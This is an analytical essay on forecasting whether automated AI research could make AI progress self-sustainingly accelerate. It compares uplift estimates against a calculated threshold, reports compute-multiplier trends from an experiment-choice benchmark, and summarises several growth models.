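Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how much additional research each improvement in AI makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is. A forecaster may care more about this than about the date of the Automated Coder.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated a threshold for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stop growing. Their calculation has three steps:

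- Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so multiplying research effort by some factor eventually multiplies efficiency by about the same factor.
- A 2.72-fold increase in efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.
- For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort at least 2.72-fold. That is 1/6.5, or 0.154, per point.

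The threshold requires each ECI point to add about 15% to research effort, doubling it every 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much uplift from AI has grown recently. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI sped engineers up. If uplift rose from 1x to the 4x reported in Anthropic's staff survey over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

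Nine percent is probably too high, because the 4x is self-reported and applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. Applying Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 would reduce the growth in research effort to about 5% per point. Using Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x instead of 4x would give less than 3%, even without the exponent.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining. With Kwa's fivefold growth, the threshold would be 0.105, and with a more recent estimate of tenfold growth, it would be 0.073, which is below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs as a whole grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would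 be 0.225. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How the level of uplift affects its growth

The threshold concerns the increase in research effort per point, so a company with a constant 4x uplift would not meet it. The level of uplift still matters if the doubling applies to the gain over 1x. Doubling that gain raises an uplift of 1.2x to 1.4x, a 17% increase, but raises an uplift of 4x to 7x, a 75% increase.

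The next table shows how fast uplift would be growing at different levels if the index rises 15 points a year. To be generous to AI, it treats uplift as if it applied to all research inputs:

| Uplift | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 0.018 per ECI point | 0.026 |
| 2x | 0.055 | 0.079 |
| 4x | 0.083 | 0.119 |
| 20x | 0.105 | 0.150 |

None of these values reaches 0.154. With Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time, uplift would not grow fast enough at any level for acceleration to sustain itself. The August forecast still doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration, because uplift grows faster near the Automated Coder in the full model. AI can also improve research by choosing better experiments, without doing more of the coding.

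### What TasteVal adds

*TasteVal*, by P-Zero Research, tests the choice of experiments separately from coding. One participant, either an AI model or a human expert, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include problems such as selecting training data, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human result became the baseline. A model that matches the expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 2x.

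Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every three months, or every 4.6 ECI points. This gives AI a way to raise research effort that Cunningham and colleagues left out, because choosing better experiments makes the chips that run them more productive. In their model, better AI raises research effort by making the chips that run AI researchers more productive.

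A doubling every 4.6 points is 0.151 per point, almost exactly the threshold. But the improvement helps only with experiments that AI directs, and experiments are only part of research spending. Research compute reportedly made up 59% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on salaries and research compute. Even if AI directed every experiment, the improvement would contribute only about 0.089 per point, and AI is far from doing that today.

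*TasteVal* therefore applies the result to an imaginary company with no human researchers. The loop there would sustain itself under almost any division of spending if each ECI point also made AI researchers about 21% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that gain at 15% to 30%. If people still received a third of the spending, the gain would have to be in the upper half of that range. If experiments also took more than about 30% of the spending, the loop would not sustain itself at any gain in the range.

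The same measurement has a large effect on the AI Futures Model. With Kokotajlo's August settings, AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments, doubles about every eight ECI points. Replacing eight with 4.6, while keeping today's coding uplift the same, raises the chance of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%. It also raises the chance of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In that scenario, better research taste is enough to make each doubling of AI's research speedup faster than the last.

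There are good reasons not to put much weight on the exact rate. Its confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, or from 0.22 down to 0.08 per point, which includes Kokotajlo's value of eight and values on both sides of the threshold. The acceleration also depends on the measure. The quality of models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear change in late 2025. When P-Zero Research hid the scoring method on four tasks, as it often is in real research, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

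P-Zero Research found no newly invented component in the 540 AI submissions it classified, or in any of the human experts' submissions. On tasks this short, people and AI both mostly combined known methods, so the results don't show how well AI would do at the rarer discoveries that might be necessary to sustain an acceleration.

### Conditions without a starting value

Tadepalli's model has two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration from software, and neither includes today's uplift. The share of research tasks that AI can do must grow fast enough, or the remaining human work will limit overall progress. AI must also become efficient enough at those tasks, or a fixed supply of chips will be spread over more and more work.

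Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations draw each input from a range chosen to cover the published evidence, so this figure is not the probability that both conditions hold. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

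These conditions hold compute fixed, but better AI also earns money that companies can spend on chips, and it may help design and build them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration once AI has automated AI research. It puts the chance at about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production, though those loops are slower.

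*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in a model of the economy. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite in the model (a singularity) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The simulation begins with software research already automated, so measuring today's uplift would help to estimate when those six years begin but would be little help in predicting how fast growth would be afterwards.
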